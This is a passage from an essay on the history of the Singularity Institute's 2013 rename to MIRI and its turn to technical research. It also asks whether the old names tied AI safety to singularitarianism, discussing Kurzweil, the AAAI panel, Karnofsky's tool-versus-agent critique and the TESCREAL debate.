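Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form, according to Timelines. The joint productions do not seem to have started in 2013, when MIRI's programme income almost disappeared. The university kept the name for its own events. Madrid hosted a Singularity Summit in November 2024, and South Africa, Brazil and India hosted others in 2024 and 2025. The Indian summit focused on AI, robotics and biotechnology.

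MIRI kept the old Summit talks after the sale. In *Welcome to Intelligence.org*, its February 2013 post introducing its new website, it offered an archive of recordings and transcripts from all seven Summits.

### Why "Machine Intelligence Research Institute"?

The institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013. It said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University.

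MIRI had asked researchers, among others, what they thought of possible names. The researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. MIRI pointed to the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory, whose names reveal little about what their researchers believe. It added that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and suited the institute's move towards technical research.

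Fox suggested that the new name had another advantage, because it let the institute drop two embarrassing terms at once, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". The second had been unwelcome in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field's reputation collapsed after years of unmet promises. Fox had worked for a software start-up that avoided the phrase even internally, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another a master's degree in AI. He also thought the new name might be too broad, because it would suit any AI laboratory, including one trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible.

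Some supporters suspected that the institute was really changing its name out of embarrassment. One said the change looked like an attempt to escape a negative image, and another thought "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. Others replied that people really did confuse the two organisations. Someone at the institute had told a contact that Singularity University had bought the Summit, and then received a sales pitch congratulating the institute on buying it. Another supporter reported that nearly everyone who did not know both organisations well mixed them up, including almost every journalist. One of the doubters could remember seeing the mistake online only once, in a British newspaper.

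The documents give more support to confusion as the immediate cause. The December press release promised a new name "so that there is no future confusion", almost two months before the institute announced one. Singularity University had also approached the institute before Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published his critique of it in May 2012, so the critique cannot have prompted the talks. If the institute had been ashamed of the word "singularity", it would have had little reason to move its website to singularity.org that June, unless it was making the brand more attractive to a buyer.

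Reputation probably did influence the choice of the new name. The institute wanted to hire researchers, and those who would feel awkward about a partisan-sounding employer were worried about how they would look to colleagues. But it is unclear from MIRI's announcement whether these researchers objected to "singularity" itself or to some of the alternatives, so the announcement is weak evidence that the old name was driving them away.

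### The turn to research

Muehlhauser called the sale part of the biggest change in the institute's operations since the first Summit. He wrote that for twelve years the institute had concentrated on building a movement through the Summit, the discussion site LessWrong and other projects. He now thought the movement was large enough to supply researchers, if the institute could afford them, and he described this as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had already moved its courses on clear thinking to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, so selling the Summit removed its other large distraction from research.

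The institute had tried the new approach the month before, in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. It wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether such problems could be solved at all, and saw only a small chance of a significant result in a week. The four believed they had found one, enough for one to three papers.

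MIRI held five more of these workshops in 2013, on logic, probability and reflection (a system's reasoning about its own reasoning). An AI that redesigns itself would need reflection to judge whether its successor will keep the same goals. In April Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The table shows how much smaller the organisation became. It is based on ProPublica's tax data and combines pay for executives and other staff.

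| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Gains from asset sales | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Total spending | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |
| Pay | $320,630 | $428,321 | $301,389 |
| Net assets at year end | $430,443 | $752,290 | $1,778,189 |

MIRI's spending fell by almost half in 2013, mostly because it no longer had a conference to run. In its first year as a research institute, it spent 30% less on staff than it had as a movement-builder. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's producer, left around the time of the sale. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January, and an executive assistant left in the spring. Donations rose, but MIRI saved more than half of that year's income and put off most of the hiring that the sale was meant to pay for.

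The change of direction lasted. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later became one of MIRI's largest donors, also gave 2013 as the year MIRI shifted from communicating the problems of AI safety to technical research. MIRI did not give up the idea of building an AI itself. In its tax filing for 2013, it put research, public awareness and advice first, but kept the option to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

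The workshops also brought in new staff. Nate Soares attended his first in December 2013, while he was working at Google. The following March, MIRI announced that it had hired him, and in June 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

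## Did the names tie AI safety to singularitarianism?

MIRI had dropped the word "singularity" from its name two years before Soares took over in 2015. People who think the word harmed AI safety may mean that it led outsiders to mistake the institute's views for Kurzweil's, that it made AI researchers keep their distance, or that the association persisted after the name changed. There is much better evidence that outsiders confused the institute's views with Kurzweil's than that the word kept researchers away.

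### Confusion with Kurzweil

John Horgan, the sceptical science journalist who spoke at the 2008 Summit, made the mistake. He interviewed Yudkowsky that year on the video conversation site Bloggingheads.tv. Years later, in his introduction to a written interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the earlier conversation had gone badly "because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil. If a journalist who had taken an interest in the subject could get this wrong, casual readers probably did too.

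The shared word was one cause, and Kurzweil's involvement was another. An outsider who knew that he was on the advisory board and took part in the first Summit could reasonably have guessed that the two men agreed, even if the institute had had a different name.

In the written interview, Yudkowsky listed his differences with Kurzweil. Kurzweil used trends in computing power to predict when AI would arrive, but Yudkowsky thought AI was a software problem, so hardware trends couldn't predict its arrival. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from humans merging with machines. By analogy, he said that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration.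 The most important difference for AI safety is that Yudkowsky denied that AI would turn out well by default.

Yudkowsky had tried to separate the views a year before the failed interview. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he gave each school a modest claim and a strong one.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions | Kurzweil, John Smart |
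| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what such minds will do | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can design minds more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, until physical limits intervene | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The strong claims conflict, although the modest ones support one another. Someone who extends Moore's law beyond the first superhuman AI to forecast 2099 is predicting the behaviour of minds that Vinge thought unpredictable. They also assume that progress will stay on the old curve after machines that think much faster than people take over the research.

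Yudkowsky explained the intelligence explosion to Horgan with a ratio, k. Suppose an AI improves itself by one unit, which lets it find a further improvement of k units, then k² units, and so on. If k is 0.5, the improvements shrink and never total more than two units. If k is 1.5, they grow, and the first ten total about 113 units. The value of k depends on facts about algorithms that nobody can infer from a graph of past progress.

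Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that some people would be escapist whether or not each improvement an AI made to itself led to a larger one, so their psychology was poor evidence about computer science. In 2007 he had complained about readers who picked up only that some nerds expected something huge to happen, and dismissed it as "geek religion". He told Horgan that he no longer used "Singularity" because it had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings. The interview's headline still used the word, although the institute was by then called MIRI.

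### Did the word put researchers off?

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view, and attributed fears of catastrophe to popular novels and films. They did not mention the Singularity Institute, which feared a catastrophe and had arguments for expecting one, and so fitted neither description.

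The panelists were as sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of losing control as they were of the singularity, so the institute could not have won them over by describing the same scenario in other terms. They were still willing to discuss it, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. The panel also agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is a large part of AI safety today.

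Talk of the singularity may even have helped bring these researchers together. Some panelists thought the study took place amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, and the chairs gave *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of that title as examples. In response, the panel recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". He said that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The institute had dropped its name during those years, but Selman attributed the shift mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. His account suggests that technical progress did more than new vocabulary to make the subject respectable.

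Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who spoke at the first Summit, deliberately avoided the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership, he explained that people had used the word in many different senses and that it had gathered "techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he chose more precise terms such as "intelligence explosion". Bostrom was a sympathetic expert, so his judgment is reasonable evidence that the word was a liability, but it doesn't show how many researchers stayed away because of it.

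Some academics used the word "singularity" without apparent embarrassment. Chalmers put it in the title of his 2010 paper, and the panel's findings reappeared as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) in the scholarly volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012 that the leading AI textbook, which Norvig co-wrote, devoted several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work.

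### What Karnofsky objected to

If the name had been a serious obstacle, one would expect it to come up in the most thorough outside critique of the institute. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, published that critique eight months before the institute changed its name. It became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. In it, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

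Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, given it goals that the institute believed were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the builders would be staking everything on a complicated, untested theory, and by the institute's own reasoning even a small mistake could be fatal.

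Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AI as a "tool" than as an "agent". Google Maps is a tool: it compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the result. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so he expected them to be able to build very advanced AI as a tool, which could then help people work out how to make an agent safe. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and so encouraged the more dangerous design. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

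He criticised the organisation just as strongly, saying that it had few impressive endorsements, rarely tested itself on smaller goals, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, equal to 22% of that year's budget.

Karnofsky's objections did not include the institute's name, which he abbreviated to "SI" without ever discussing what the letters stood for. Other people had pointed him to Kurzweil and Thiel as impressive supporters, but after watching both speak at Summits he concluded that they probably disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil thought safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. The Summit had therefore helped him distinguish their views from the institute's. Although he already doubted the institute's value to donors, in 2010 he used the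 GiveWell blog to encourage interested readers to join him at that year's conference.

Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted much of it, especially the complaints about past competence. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he argued that tools have hidden dangers too, so their designers would need the same safety expertise. He also argued that developers would have strong incentives to build agents. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents.

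The most specific evidence that the name misled people about the argument itself comes from Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute. He wrote that many people thought its case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion: "After all, we call ourselves the 'Singularity Institute'". He said the case was broader. In his view, machines would eventually do most work because they are so easy to copy and modify. They would not necessarily do what people wanted, but research could improve the odds and should start early. Even without an explosion, cheap hardware might allow one capable AI to become ten billion copies almost at once.

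He also admitted that the institute had acquired "some bad reputation" that a new organisation could avoid, and that AI risk reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. A new name could help with the reputation but not with the resemblance, which comes from the idea that a machine might end the world. Karnofsky later recalled being sceptical of the community that introduced him to MIRI, so his doubt was also about people rather than a name.

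### The TESCREAL argument

The most influential attempt to tie AI safety to singularitarianism came in 2023, ten years after the institute changed its name. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for seven movements they regard as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, and longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

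Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They start from the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks. Engineers can test a system built for a specific job against its requirements. AGI has no defined job, so in their view nobody can test it properly for safety, and they find it puzzling that so many people treat building it as an obvious goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces this goal to values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, adds that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists survive in the movements that want AGI.

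Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls people who want to build AGI quickly "boosters" and people who fear it will kill everyone "doomers", and says both groups have common origins. Gebru and Torres argue that both use visions of paradise or extinction to justify expensive projects, while AI already harms minorities and the environment.

The old names make it easier to link AI safety to singularitarianism. Globaia's online guide to Gebru and Torres's paper lists the Singularity Institute, Singularity University and the Singularity Summit together under singularitarianism. But Gebru and Torres do not need the names to establish the connection. The Singularity Institute is now called MIRI, and anyone can still read what Yudkowsky wrote for the Extropians and the singularitarians.

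In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument and compares the bundle with liberal democracy. American Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but they similarly share the assumptions that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology.

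Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a shared creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist or an Extropian. Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts. Whether a person puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe AI may cause human extinction within 30 years, whatever they think about future generations. This is a good reply to the claim that worry about AI depends on longtermism, because extinction that soon would also kill people alive today.

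Other critics are harsher. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who want a left-wing futurism, call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that leaves out the progressive wing of each movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the idea "highly polemical" and said it omits other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

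The history supports Gebru and Torres's claim that AI safety and singularitarianism have common origins. It gives much less support to the idea that they share a purpose, because the institute abandoned its founding aim within about three years and has since adopted the opposite one.

### MIRI's origins in recent coverage

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Profiles of Yudkowsky often present the institute's origins as a conversion story, in which he set out to build a superintelligence and now wants to prevent one. MIRI describes its own history in much the same way.

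Some critics use AI safety's origins to discredit its warnings. The science writer Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the longtermists together, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It* for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". The *New York Times* called its profile of Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". The word "prophet" recalls the "geek religion" jibe of 2007, but the religious comparison here doesn't rely on the word "singularity".

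### Is MIRI still singularitarian?

The link was largely accurate when the institute began, because its founders chose the label for themselves. Whether it is still accurate depends on how well Yudkowsky's definition from 2000 fits what MIRI wants now. MIRI calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky wants a treaty imposing the halt to allow military strikes on countries that break it, even nuclear powers.

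This position is recent. In 2012 Muehlhauser thought a ban would be unenforceable because AI research requires "a few computers", while nuclear weapons require rare materials that inspectors can track. Yudkowsky told Horgan he could not see how any law he might reasonably pass would delay AI for very long.

Someone at MIRI who campaigns for the halt expects greater-than-human intelligence to come from technology rather than from destiny or magic, as the 2000 definition requires. They also expect to share everyone else's fate, even if it is extinction. They may well think superintelligence is desirable, but only once somebody knows how to make it safe.

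The campaigner fails the requirement to make a singularity more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a halt there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI this century, and a 5% chance that it goes well if they do. A halt lowers the chance of building it to 50%, but raises the chance that it goes well if it is built to 60%. The chance of any AI singularity falls from 90% to 50%, while the chance of a good one rises from 4.5% to 30%. Because the definition did not require a good outcome, the campaigner counts as an opponent of the singularity, even though the halt makes the outcome the original singularitarians hoped for much more likely.

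Yudkowsky and Soares keep one part of the old programme. They suggest using the time to make some people more intelligent, so that those people can solve alignment. If that produced minds well beyond today's human range, it would be a singularity in Vinge's sense, and working towards it would count as singularitarian activism.

The campaigner easily meets Kurzweil's looser definition of a singularitarian, which requires only understanding the Singularity and reflecting on it, and Torres probably does too. Since the label then covers both MIRI and its fiercest critics, readers can infer little from it about what either wants.

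### Has anyone measured the association?

No survey or media study appears to have measured how many people associate AI safety with singularitarianism, or how much the institute's name contributed. A useful study would compare coverage of the institute before and after its name change in January 2013 with coverage of a similar organisation that never used the word "singularity".

The nearest comparison is the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. It studied many of the same risks under a neutral name and with Oxford's prestige, and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his best-known book. Critics of TESCREAL still describe him and Yudkowsky as leaders of the movement. The comparison is imperfect because Bostrom is also a self-described transhumanist, but it shows that a neutral name was not enough to prevent the association.
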